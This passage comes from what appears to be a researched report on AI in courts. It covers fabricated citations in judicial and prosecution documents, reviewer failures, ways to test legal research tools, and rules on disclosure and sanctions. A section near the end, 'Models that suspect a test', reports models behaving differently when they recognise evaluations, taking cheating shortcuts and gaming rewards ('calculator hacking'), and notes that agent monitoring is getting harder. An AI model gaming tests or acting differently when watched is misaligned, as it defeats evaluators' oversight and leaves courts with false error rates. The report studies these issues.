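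This second failure is more worrying than the first, because a skipped review can explain the errors in the original order but not the one that remained in its replacement. Either chambers did not put the replacement through the normal review, or the review missed a case that anyone with a legal database could have checked in a minute. Perhaps the staff fixed only what the state had complained about. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, although the press had questioned that case almost three months earlier.

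The state also asked him to put the original order back on the docket to complete the record. He refused on 1 August, calling the errors clerical and adding that "no further explanation is warranted", as quoted in ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He later wrote that he had not wanted anybody, including people without lawyers, to cite a flawed draft. That concern was reasonable, but he could have addressed it by marking the order as withdrawn. The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they called themselves "lucky" to have it.

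Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft before he sees it. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft, which should catch invented cases like *Cousins*. But of the roughly 25 false or unsupported items in the July order, *Cousins* is the only one known to be a case. The others were parties, witnesses, events and quotations from a statute. The second clerk would have to compare the draft with the record and the law to catch them.

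### What the appeals court decided and left open

Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law until the case was over, and the state appealed. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. All three judges agreed on that result, but only two joined the rest of the opinion, which refers to "extraordinarily grave errors" and a "botch job".

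AI was not responsible for everything the court criticised. The tool probably produced much of the invented material, but Wingate decided to block the law. He maintained that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning. The two judges disagreed and thought he had also misread Supreme Court precedent. They wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. They did not establish whether the district court or the AI had done this, and they relied on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose.

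All the fabrications that Robinson and Arrington list were in the restraining order or its corrected version, but the appeal concerned the later injunction. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. That is hard to answer because nobody can rerun a judge's decision without the false material, though giving the case to a new judge largely avoids the question.

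The remedy was hard on the plaintiffs, who did not cause the errors. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case proceeds, although the appeals court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The court imposed no sanction on Wingate.

### An intern in New Jersey and a prosecutor in England

At about the same time, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotations, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Gultekin-Várkonyi credits Neals with detecting the errors, but Neals (2025) wrote in a letter that he acted after the defence lawyers pointed them out on 22 July, when the opinion had been public for three weeks.

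A law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, although both Neals and the law school prohibited it. As in Mississippi, an early draft then went onto the docket before the usual review. The ban may have made the errors harder to catch, because reviewers who believe nobody used AI are less likely to check whether a case exists, and an intern who has broken a rule has a reason not to mention it.

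Neals has now put his ban in writing, which makes the rule clearer but will not help anyone detect violations. In a footnote to the final opinion, he disclosed that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but did not mention AI.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes an English High Court judgment of 29 October 2026. The boy, now 14, faces a charge over something he allegedly did when he was 11. His solicitors asked the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to reconsider. On 21 April a senior prosecutor decided to continue, and her written record referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, a case that does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later.

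The judgment number, 3529, should have been enough to make a reader suspicious. English courts number their judgments in order through the year, and a criminal appeal judgment from 22 September 2026 is number 1302. At that pace, the court would need about two years to reach 3529.

No one outside the CPS saw the record until 7 October, when the boy's lawyers received it and found that the case did not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The lawyers replied that this decision did not contain the legal points she had attributed to the nonexistent case. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome of the boy's challenge.

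The judgment does not mention AI. The *Guardian* linked the error to an AI search answer, but the CPS acknowledged only an error in internet research. The CPS also told the newspaper that its AI policy requires human checks for accuracy. A superior confirmed this decision, but there is no sign that they looked up the case.

CPS lawyers had earlier cited two nonexistent authorities when opposing an extradition appeal, according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. A junior barrister copied both into a second document, and nobody noticed that they did not exist when the court considered whether to let the appeal go ahead. The same barrister later questioned the citations internally, shortly before the other side did. The lawyers left them out of their main written argument but did not tell the court why.

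The CPS then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the lawyer responsible and found no similar problem. That is reassuring, although by the 3/*n* rule the lawyer's true rate of such problems could still be nearly 4%.

A trial judge can also adopt a party's false citation, because American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia judge signed an order refusing to reopen a divorce. The order, which the husband's lawyer had apparently written, relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

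### How far courts can rely on the other side

Opposing lawyers found most of these errors. They have a strong motive to look, and they know the case well enough to notice an invented plaintiff. But they may catch a smaller share of errors than it appears, because the errors they miss often never become public.

The other side may be making the same kind of mistake. In a dispute over a lawyer's fees, a federal judge in Mississippi found AI-created errors in both parties' briefs and removed all four lawyers from the case, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. People without lawyers are less able to check an opponent's citations. The other side also can't check a document unless it receives a copy. The boy's lawyers waited more than five months for the prosecutor's record, then found the false case within days of getting it.

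Filings by people without lawyers often reach the court without any professional review. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, lists confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors and related false citations. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the first 100 entries to people or companies without lawyers, a group that includes lawyers representing themselves. Another 18% involve lawyers or law firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

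This could be because law firms catch many errors before filing, but there could be other reasons, as with the similar split in Charlotin's American cases.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers cannot check everything, so they look for signs of careless work, such as clumsy prose, odd formatting or an argument that trails off. Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error. If 70% of the bad drafts and 10% of the good ones look careless, a draft that looks fine has about a 3.6% chance of containing a serious error. Then suppose everyone uses a model to polish their writing, and only 10% of the bad drafts look careless, the same share as the good ones. The chance that a draft that looks fine contains a serious error rises to 10%, the same as for any draft. Reviewers can no longer use a draft's appearance to judge whether it contains a serious error, even though the number of errors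 has not changed.

Good writing can also mislead a court when there is no citation to check. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the case of Jerome Gibson, whom an English court sentenced to 44 months in prison for offences including serious assault. Prosecutors had relied on a statement about the effect of the crimes on the victim. To get the highest sentence, a police officer had given Copilot the victim's interview and asked for "the most tear-jerking" version possible. Comparing the statement's facts with the interview might not have revealed the problem, because the statement drew on what the victim had said. But judges read such statements partly to learn how strongly the victim felt, and the officer had asked Copilot to add emotion.

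Checking also takes much of the time that a model saves. A court or law firm that takes on more work because drafting is faster may no longer have time to check carefully. Checking becomes more tedious as models improve, because errors are rarer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 1.23% of the best GPT-4o model's citations were false, so a checker would read about 81 citations for each false one, and few people will check the eightieth as carefully as the first.

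Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if each one relies on the others. If one careful reviewer misses 30% of errors, three equally careful reviewers working independently would miss only 2.7% (0.3³). But if each of the three checks less carefully because two others are also checking, and so misses 70%, together they would miss about 34% (0.7³), which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

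The extradition case shows how this can happen. Lee, quoted by Legal Futures, points out that later readers may assume somebody has already checked a citation because it appears in more than one document, when the second document may simply repeat the first. Software can create a similar problem, because a clerk who sees no warning from a cite-checking tool may conclude that a citation is fine. Both American judges wrote that their cite-checking tools use AI and that they expect clerks to verify the tools' work, but that only helps if the clerks look at the citations the tools did not flag.

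Omissions, such as the public comments that Claude Fable 5 never opened, are even harder to notice. Every error found in the court cases was a false statement. If Perplexity had also left out a real declaration important to the state's case, the order would have looked complete. The state's lawyers might have noticed the omission, but they could have assumed that the judge had read the declaration and found it unconvincing.

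### Do judges trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that the persuasive, humanlike text of language models encourages this bias among lawyers. That is plausible, but the best evidence about judges comes from their use of risk scores such as COMPAS, and it does not show that judges defer to machines.

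Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's March 2026 review found no sign that judges rely too much on these scores. Judges often override them, and a field trial of 1,891 cases found no significant effect from giving a judge the score. A trial of that size could still have missed a change of up to about 4.5 percentage points, assuming that half the cases included a score and that decisions would otherwise split evenly. But the trial is good evidence that judges don't simply do what a machine recommends.

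A high rate of overrides does not show that judges are good at spotting bad advice. A judge who overrides 40% of a tool's scores at random still accepts 60% of the wrong scores and rejects 40% of the right ones. To show that judges scrutinize scores well, a study would have to find that they reject wrong scores more often than right ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that there is only limited evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

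It is also doubtful that the findings apply to drafted text. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out studies mainly about legal research or document generation. A risk score is a single number that a judge sees alongside the case file and can form an opinion without. A draft order already contains a selection of facts and precedents and a framing of the question, so a judge who starts from it may never form an independent view. Rejecting a draft also takes more work than ignoring a score, because it means writing another one. Judges know that a score comes from a machine, but Neals did not know that his intern had used ChatGPT.

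Judges may do better with text than with predictions about a defendant's future, because they can read a cited case but cannot check a prediction when they decide. Many have also spent years correcting drafts by young clerks, and publicity about false citations has given them reason to be suspicious. An experiment could test whether these advantages outweigh automation bias by giving judges drafts with planted errors and telling only some of them that a model wrote the text. If the judges who were told missed more errors than the others, that would be direct evidence of automation bias.

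The court cases are weaker evidence of automation bias than they first appear. The Mississippi clerk and the New Jersey intern may have trusted their tools too much, but both judges said that the people who should have reviewed the drafts had no chance to do so. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed a colleague's written decision and may not have known that any of it was AI-generated. Training these reviewers to be more sceptical of AI would have helped little unless they also knew that someone had used it.

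## Testing a model before a court relies on it

Reviewers can check a tool's work sensibly only if they know how often it fails and in what ways. Courts seldom have that information. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in use or development in the UK's civil, family and administrative justice systems, but found public evaluations of only a small minority. Those evaluations tended to measure whether staff felt they had saved time and liked the output. None examined whether human oversight of a tool works in practice.

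A court could run its own test. Suppose a state appeals court is choosing between two research tools that its clerks would use to find the controlling case on a question of state law.

### Choosing the task and the questions

The court should define the task this narrowly because a model's success at one legal task is weak evidence of success at another. According to Ho and Martin, the top model now scores nearly 89% on LegalBench, a leading collection of legal reasoning tasks. But Grimmelman and colleagues argue that a benchmark score predicts accuracy reliably only if a court needs exactly what the benchmark tests. They cite a privacy-policy study that one of them co-wrote, in which a model's success on one legal question did not appear to predict its success on others in the same narrow field.

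The court should also define errors in writing before anyone sees an answer. For this task, an answer fails if it cites an invented case, misrepresents a real one or omits the controlling case. Graders who define errors afterwards may be tempted to excuse a tool they already like.

The answers to the test questions must not be in the model's training data, which rules out questions from well-known decisions. The court could take questions from cases it decided after that data ends. A tool that can run searches may still find the published opinion that answers a question, so the court would have to block that opinion from the results or use cases it has not yet decided.

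Real requests also seem to predict a model's behaviour better than questions written to be difficult. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the rates with those seen after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparisons. Prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them predicted it in seven.

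The method was less exact about the rates themselves, which were generally within two to five times the forecast. The study counted misbehaviour such as deceiving a user about tool use, not legal errors. The study supports using real requests in a test, but a court should not expect the error rate in its test to closely match the rate in daily use.

### Setting a baseline and varying the conditions

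An error rate of 8% is hard to interpret until the court knows how often its clerks make the same errors. Some clerks should answer the same questions as the model, with their usual tools and deadlines, and the graders should not know who or what wrote each answer. A separate group should answer the questions using the model and checking its output, since that is how the court plans to use it.

The court should then reword some questions as different clerks might, swap the order of the parties in them, and repeat other questions unchanged. Testing only one wording could easily mislead the court, as the insurance disputes showed.

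Rewording questions tests a tool's consistency, but it does not replace asking more questions. Suppose the court asks 60 questions in five wordings each and finds no errors in the 300 answers. If the tool's success depends on the question and not on the wording, the court has in effect run only 60 trials. The highest plausible error rate is then about 5% (3/60), not 1% (3/300).

The test must use the same product that clerks will use, with the same model version, settings and database. Williams and colleagues found that their largest forecasting errors came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real product. The largest error in their GPT-5.4 forecasts was 21-fold, but it would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the product.

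A vendor could also give a court a different product from the one it sells to everyone else. Ho and Martin cite Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app, with cars that never arrived. They give no example of an AI company doing this to a court, but they want contracts to limit a vendor's ability to treat judges differently from other customers.

### How many questions the test needs

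If a model gives 300 independent answers with no errors, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on its error rate at about 1%. One error raises that limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

To estimate a rate that is not close to zero, the court needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

answers, where *p* is the expected rate and *d* is the margin of error. For a rate of 6.57%, the share of GPT-5.1's citations that were false, a margin of two percentage points requires about 590 citations. Halving the margin to one point would take four times as many.

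This formula assumes that errors occur independently, which is doubtful for citations in the same document. If each brief has *m* citations, the court should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. *ρ* measures how much errors cluster within briefs, from 0 for no clustering to 1 if each brief's citations are all correct or all false. If all the false citations are in half of the briefs, as in the earlier example, *ρ* is about 0.07. With 20 citations per brief, the court would then need about 1,380 citations from 69 briefs, instead of 590 from 30.

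### Choosing between two tools

Suppose the court asks both tools and its clerks the same 300 questions, and no answer contains more than one error. The table shows invented results. The last column gives the share of each kind of error that a clerk's check would miss. The court could measure this share by planting errors in sample answers.

| Error | Tool A | Tool B | Clerks without a tool | Missed by a check |
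|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an invented case | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2% |
| Misrepresents a real case | 6 | 15 | 5 | 20% |
| Omits the controlling case | 18 | 6 | 10 | 80% |
| All errors | 24 | 30 | 15 | |
| Expected errors after a check | 15.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 | |

Tool A makes fewer errors, but about twice as many of its errors would survive a check, because most of them are omissions.

The court might also decide that some errors do more harm than others. Tool B would still be the better choice unless misrepresenting a case were more than about five times as harmful as omitting one.

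The difference in omissions is unlikely to be due to chance. If the tools never failed on the same question, two equally good tools would produce a split as uneven as 18 to 6 only about 2% of the time. But the difference between Tool B's 8.0 remaining errors and the clerks' 9.0 is far too small to matter, so the case for buying Tool B would depend on how much time it saves.

Grading 900 answers at 20 minutes each would take one lawyer 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. Courts that use the same product for similar questions could share the work.

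### Retesting and keeping records

The court would have to repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, because newer versions are not always better. For example, the rate of false citations rose from 1.23% with GPT-4o to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, the court would need about 200 independent citations from each version. It should also keep some questions secret so that the vendor cannot adjust the product to do well on them.

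The court needs to save every prompt and answer, the model's version and settings, the documents it retrieved and the graders' decisions, so that another party can repeat the test. If the vendor later withdraws the model, an expert could still regrade the saved answers. The record must include the wordings that produced inconvenient answers, or it will not guard against prompt shopping.

### How courts treat surveys, word searches and experts

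Courts already accept some measurements of how people understand words. Grimmelmann and colleagues note that more than 1,000 trademark surveys appeared in reported American cases between 1991 and 2012. In a dispute over the name "Fish-Fri", for example, the court needs to know whether shoppers take the name to mean one company's coating mix or any mix for frying fish.

Survey experts have standard ways to select shoppers, present the product, order the questions and include control questions. The other side still attacks the wording, and judges give less weight to surveys with poor methods. Even a good survey is only one piece of evidence about whether shoppers are likely to be confused.

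Courts are still debating corpus searches, a method known as corpus linguistics. In *State v. Rasabout* (2015), Utah judge Thomas Lee asked whether a person "discharges" a gun once per shot or once per burst. He found 86 examples of the word near a term for a firearm. In 27 it meant a single shot, in one it meant several, and in the other 58 the meaning was unclear.

Anyone can rerun Lee's search and dispute how he classified the examples. But law professor Kevin Tobia still found such methods "surprisingly unreliable", and supporters of the methods have published replies. Opponents have much more to dispute when a method depends on a prompt and a frequently updated model.

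Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be the product of reliable principles and methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested a method and what its error rate is. The test described above would help answer both questions.

Rule 702 applies to experts the parties call, although rule-makers have proposed extending its standard to some machine output. It does not cover a judge who consults a chatbot in chambers. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare that to recruiting an expert nobody can cross-examine. They would prefer each side to commission its own study, in which an expert specifies the models, prompts, variations and statistical tests. The other side could then ask why the expert chose Claude over ChatGPT, or wrote "plaintiff" instead of the person's name.

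Testing a model this way would make its answer about ordinary meaning far more credible, but it would remove much of the savings that made models attractive for small cases. A tenant who cannot afford a survey probably cannot afford two weeks of an expert's time either. Courts could spread the cost by validating one method against surveys on many words and reusing it, though nobody has yet shown that a method validated on some words works on new ones.

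Grimmelmann and colleagues also point out that no experiment can show that a model has found the correct legal meaning, only how its answers compare with other measures, such as surveys or judges' opinions. They are more optimistic about routine tasks with answers that people can check, such as finding contract clauses that specify where the parties must sue or spotting procedural mistakes in filings. Catching those mistakes could save people a second trip to the courthouse.

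### A court-run system for comparing models

Judges who want to try the leading models mostly have to use personal accounts or whatever their legal research provider offers. Ho and Martin propose a "playground", a secure system in which judges could put the same question to several models, inspect each model's sources and intermediate steps, and compare the results with conventional research.

The courts would run the interface and keep the records, while the models would stay on the companies' servers. Judges would start with public documents only. The contracts would forbid the companies from keeping judges' prompts or training on them, limit which employees could see them, and require notice of significant model changes. Without such terms, an AI company being sued could in principle study the judge's past prompts to plan its defence.

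Stanford University already runs a similar system, built on free software called LibreChat. Ho and Martin report that it needs one or two full-time engineers, one part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 students and staff, probably a dollar or two per person. By comparison, South Korea has spent more than $7 million on a language model for its courts.

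Stanford's costs are good evidence that courts could afford access to the models, but those costs do not include testing, such as the 300 hours of grading in the example above. Judges might also use the system more than the average student does, particularly to run agents through long records.

The playground would have trouble testing the products that judges use most. It could connect to general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have declined to take part in other comparisons. Courts could refuse to buy from companies that do not allow independent tests. Ho and Martin recommend that the whole judiciary negotiate together, though they concede that it may spend little compared with a mid-sized company with engineers. The judiciary may have more influence over legal publishers, because judges are particularly important customers for them.

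Ho and Martin also want judges and clerks to meet periodically to share useful methods and unexpected failures. These meetings would help people learn, but they would not give an error rate, because judges would choose their own questions and could report only the failures they noticed. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to select questions at random and find the right answers independently.

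The playground also would not show how carefully a judge checks an answer on a busy day, or what happens to the people in the case. Sargeant found no study of how AI assistance affected people whose cases went through a UK court or advice service.

Even with these limits, the proposal is better than a ban or no policy. A ban would leave judges with little experience of the tools lawyers use in cases before them, and clerks could still use those tools on their own phones. If each court instead chose its own products without central support, few would have the staff to test them.

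A court could also run an open model on its own computers, which would let it keep one version as long as it liked. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts have the technical staff for this. The best open models are also still somewhat behind the leading commercial ones.

### Rare failures and new kinds of cases

A test of a few hundred questions will usually miss a rare failure. The 21-fold error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts involved "calculator hacking", a way models game their training rewards. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate after release was 35.2. At the actual rate, a 300-question test has only about a 10% chance of including at least one failure, and a 95% chance would take about 8,500 questions. If courts asked a model a million questions a year, they would encounter about 350 such failures.

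An error rate can also rise without any change to the model. Suppose a tool is wrong on 2% of ordinary contract questions and 20% of questions about a new housing law. If housing questions make up 5% of the court's work, the overall error rate is 2.9%. If they grow to 30% after a wave of evictions, the overall rate rises to 7.4%. The court should therefore report results for each type of case and add new test questions as its work changes. OpenAI similarly warns about testing models on old public chat records, because people now use AI differently.

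### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

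Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, support the same conclusion. In 43% of transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

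Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and naming a false aim changed them substantially in the opposite direction.

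According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6, could recognise safety tests and change their behaviour. A court would therefore not avoid this problem by running an open model on its own computers.

None of these experiments involved legal research, where the risk is probably greatest for agents that must read thousands of documents. Such an agent could skip some of them and still write a confident memo. If the agent reads more carefully when a task looks like a test, the court will underestimate how much it skips in ordinary work.

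Using real requests should reduce this risk. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely when answering real past conversations as in actual use. The court should also avoid hinting at what the graders are looking for. For example, the test should include an instruction to confirm that every case exists only if clerks will always include it in their own prompts.

Even a good test needs to be followed by checks on the model's real work. Developers often use a second model to watch what an agent does and read its reasoning, but this may become less dependable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

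A court can have people check a random sample of the tool's answers. Checking 25 a month would give it 300 after a year, enough to support an estimated error rate below about 1% if none was wrong. If the vendor replaced the model halfway through the year, only 150 of those answers would come from the current version, enough to support only an estimate below about 2%.

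## Who must check, disclose and answer for AI output

The person who signs a document is usually responsible for it, even if a model wrote it. Lawyers are responsible for their briefs and judges for their rulings. Since 2025, courts and legislators have added duties specific to AI, though some of the most ambitious are still drafts or do not yet apply.

### Checking what goes into a filing

Long before ChatGPT, American lawyers had duties that now apply to their use of AI output. The duty of competence includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of the technology they use. The duty of candour forbids them from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court or leaving one uncorrected. A lawyer who cites an invented case believing it is real does not knowingly make a false statement, but must correct the citation on learning the truth. Rule 11 partly fills this gap in federal civil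 cases, because lawyers who sign a filing certify that they made a reasonable inquiry first.

A stricter rule took effect in Florida on 15 June 2026. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After hearing from the signer, a court can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

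Signers vouch that a filing has "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge, but their promise about the authorities it cites has no such qualification. A lawyer who honestly believed a fake case was real has therefore broken the rule as written, although the judge may choose not to punish the violation. Read literally, the rule also covers typing errors, such as citing volume 624 instead of 642.

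New York's Part 161 applies specifically to lawyers and parties who use AI. They must understand its capabilities and limits, and make sure their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authorities, according to NY Daily Record (2026). Florida's duty applies to every filing, so a court doesn't have to establish whether a lawyer used a model, which the lawyer may deny.

Both rules clearly cover fabricated authority. Florida's is less clear about misrepresented authority, since a lawyer can give the right name, volume and page for a real case and still misstate its holding. Neither rule does much about omissions. The duty of candour requires lawyers to tell the court about binding authority against their client, but only if they know of it, so it doesn't cover a case they never learned of because their research tool missed it.

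### Whether sanctions deter careless filing

Federal courts dealt with AI errors in 367 cases in 2025 and in more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026). Some penalties are severe. A federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months, removed him and his firm from the case, and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees. A court in Oregon permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims after repeated violations that included citing apparently hallucinated authorities, and ordered their out-of-state lawyer to pay more than $80,000 of the other side's fees. Their local lawyer, who had failed to participate meaningfully in the case, had to pay more than $14,000.

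The second figure shows that courts may punish a lawyer who puts their name on a filing without checking it. Clients can suffer too, as they did here when they lost their claims in the dismissal.

If the first quarter's pace continued, there would be about 880 federal cases in a year, 2.4 times the 2025 total. Neither this faster pace nor the later fall in Charlotin's worldwide count proves whether sanctions deter lawyers. Lawyers' use of AI was also growing and judges were looking harder for errors when the pace rose, and Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to check random samples of briefs from before and after courts announced heavy penalties.

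Penalties may become less effective at making lawyers check AI output as models improve. Suppose that checking a brief takes eight hours, worth $2,400 at $300 an hour, and that a lawyer caught with false authority pays $50,000. If half of unchecked briefs contain false authority and courts punish one in ten of those, skipping the check costs the lawyer $2,500 on average (0.5 × 0.1 × $50,000), slightly more than it saves. If a better model cuts the share of briefs with false authority to 10%, the expected penalty falls to $500, and a lawyer who considered only money would stop checking.

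Courts could restore the incentive by catching more errors, for example by running software on every filing to look for nonexistent cases. Larger fines would have less effect on people without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. They have no licence to lose, may not know that chatbots invent cases, and often cannot afford the databases they would need to verify citations.

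### Telling the court that a party used AI

Florida's new rule replaced a mix of local orders. One of them, the Seventh Judicial Circuit's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order*, required lawyers and litigants to disclose on the face of a filing that they had used generative AI and to certify that they had checked it. The state supreme court called such orders reasonable but barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.

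Disclosure can help reviewers decide what to check. Judge Neals's staff might have checked the CorMedix draft differently if they had known that an intern had used ChatGPT. But disclosure is useful for this only if it sets some documents apart from others. If 62% of lawyers use AI, as in Texas, and all of them say so on every filing, a clerk who checks only the labelled filings will still have to check most filings. Lawyers may also be unsure whether they need to disclose a Westlaw search with an AI summary.

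England and Wales may adopt a narrower approach. In autumn 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, rejected a general duty to declare AI use in court documents and a requirement that parties ask permission to use AI (Carolino, 2026, *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*). But it recommended that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and that experts declare their use of AI.

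This distinction makes sense because a judge can check a lawyer's argument by reading the cases but cannot check a witness's memory against a source. A declaration like this might have deterred the police officer who asked Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement, though that was a criminal case and the proposal covers only civil ones. A declaration would not catch a witness who lies or does not realise how much a model changed the meaning of their statement.

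The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to turn the recommendations into rules. One judge has already told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

### What judges may use models for

Judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name and must always read the underlying documents, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025). This edition was still current in August 2026.

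The reading requirement deals with omissions better than any rule about citations, because a judge who reads the file can notice a crucial letter that the summary left out. But reading the file also takes back much of the time saved by using a model. No judge could have read all 88,800 comments on the environmental-review regulations, so a judge who followed the requirement strictly could not have relied on Claude Fable 5's memorandum.

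The guidance treats AI as potentially useful for administrative work and for summarising text. It advises against using AI to find new legal information that the judge cannot verify independently, which remains good advice however capable the models become. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment looks dated now that GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs of the car accident case, although a convincing analysis can still be wrong.

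Some of the guidance's other advice will help judges catch only careless users. It lists American spelling and unfamiliar cases as signs that a litigant has used AI, but anyone can ask a model for British spelling. It also warns judges about "white text", hidden instructions that a computer can read but a person cannot see. In response, it stresses judges' personal responsibility, but a judge also needs software that reveals the hidden text.

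American federal judges have less public guidance. Ho and Martin report that a task force in the courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 on using, buying and securing AI tools. The task force cautioned against delegating core judicial functions. The guidance is not public, so a losing party cannot tell whether a judge followed it. In August 2026 Ho and Martin wrote that courts still lacked a "settled institutional strategy".

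A warning against delegating decisions addresses the most serious misuse, but might not have prevented the errors in Judge Wingate's order. His clerk used Perplexity to help draft it, which a court might reasonably regard as research rather than delegation.

California's statewide rule expressly allows an individual court to ban generative AI in chambers, according to Ho and Martin. A ban protects confidential material and prevents errors if people obey it, but the New Jersey intern disobeyed one. Ho and Martin question how a ban would apply to Google searches, which increasingly return AI-written answers. A clerk could therefore break a ban accidentally.

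### Whether a chatbot is an outside adviser

The code of conduct for US federal judges forbids ex parte communications but does not define them. The term traditionally means contact with one side in a case without the other. Scher suggests, in what he calls a novel argument, that a judge who asks a chatbot about a pending case may break this rule. He thinks the drafters of the model code behind the federal one may have meant to cover communication with any outsider, because they also applied the restriction to law professors.

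On that reading, a chatbot resembles an adviser more than a reference book, because it answers the judge's own question in conversation and may give someone else a different answer to the same question. The rules let judges consult their staff, and let them get written advice from a disinterested legal expert if they give the parties a chance to respond. Scher argues that a general chatbot fits neither exception.

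Good intentions would not excuse a breach. West Virginia's highest court found that a judge acted improperly when he phoned a medical centre about a case over an injured child's insurance money, although he said he only wanted to speed things up.

One objection to making judges disclose chatbot use is that they already consult dictionaries without telling anyone. They also search Westlaw, where the results depend on what they type, and nobody regards its publisher as a secret adviser. Nor does a chatbot represent either party. Scher answers that dictionary definitions are static, whereas the parties cannot meaningfully review what a chatbot told a judge.

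That is a real difference, but judges can reduce it by publishing the question and the answer, as Newsom did. He published them with his opinion, too late for the parties to influence the ruling. If he had sent them to both sides beforehand, they could have tried other wordings and pointed out mistakes, much as they could with a legal expert's advice. Scher's argument therefore supports a duty to give notice better than it supports a ban.

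The argument is strongest when the model's developer is a party, because the court would then be using one side's product to help decide the case. Asking a model about questions of fact is also risky, because American judges generally may not investigate facts on their own unless those facts are beyond reasonable dispute, and a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that they are.

Notice would expose a biased question or an obvious mistake, but it would not make the model's answer a valid measure of ordinary meaning. A party without a lawyer also might not know how to challenge the answer.

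### European rules for court systems

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The list also covers similar systems for resolving disputes outside court.

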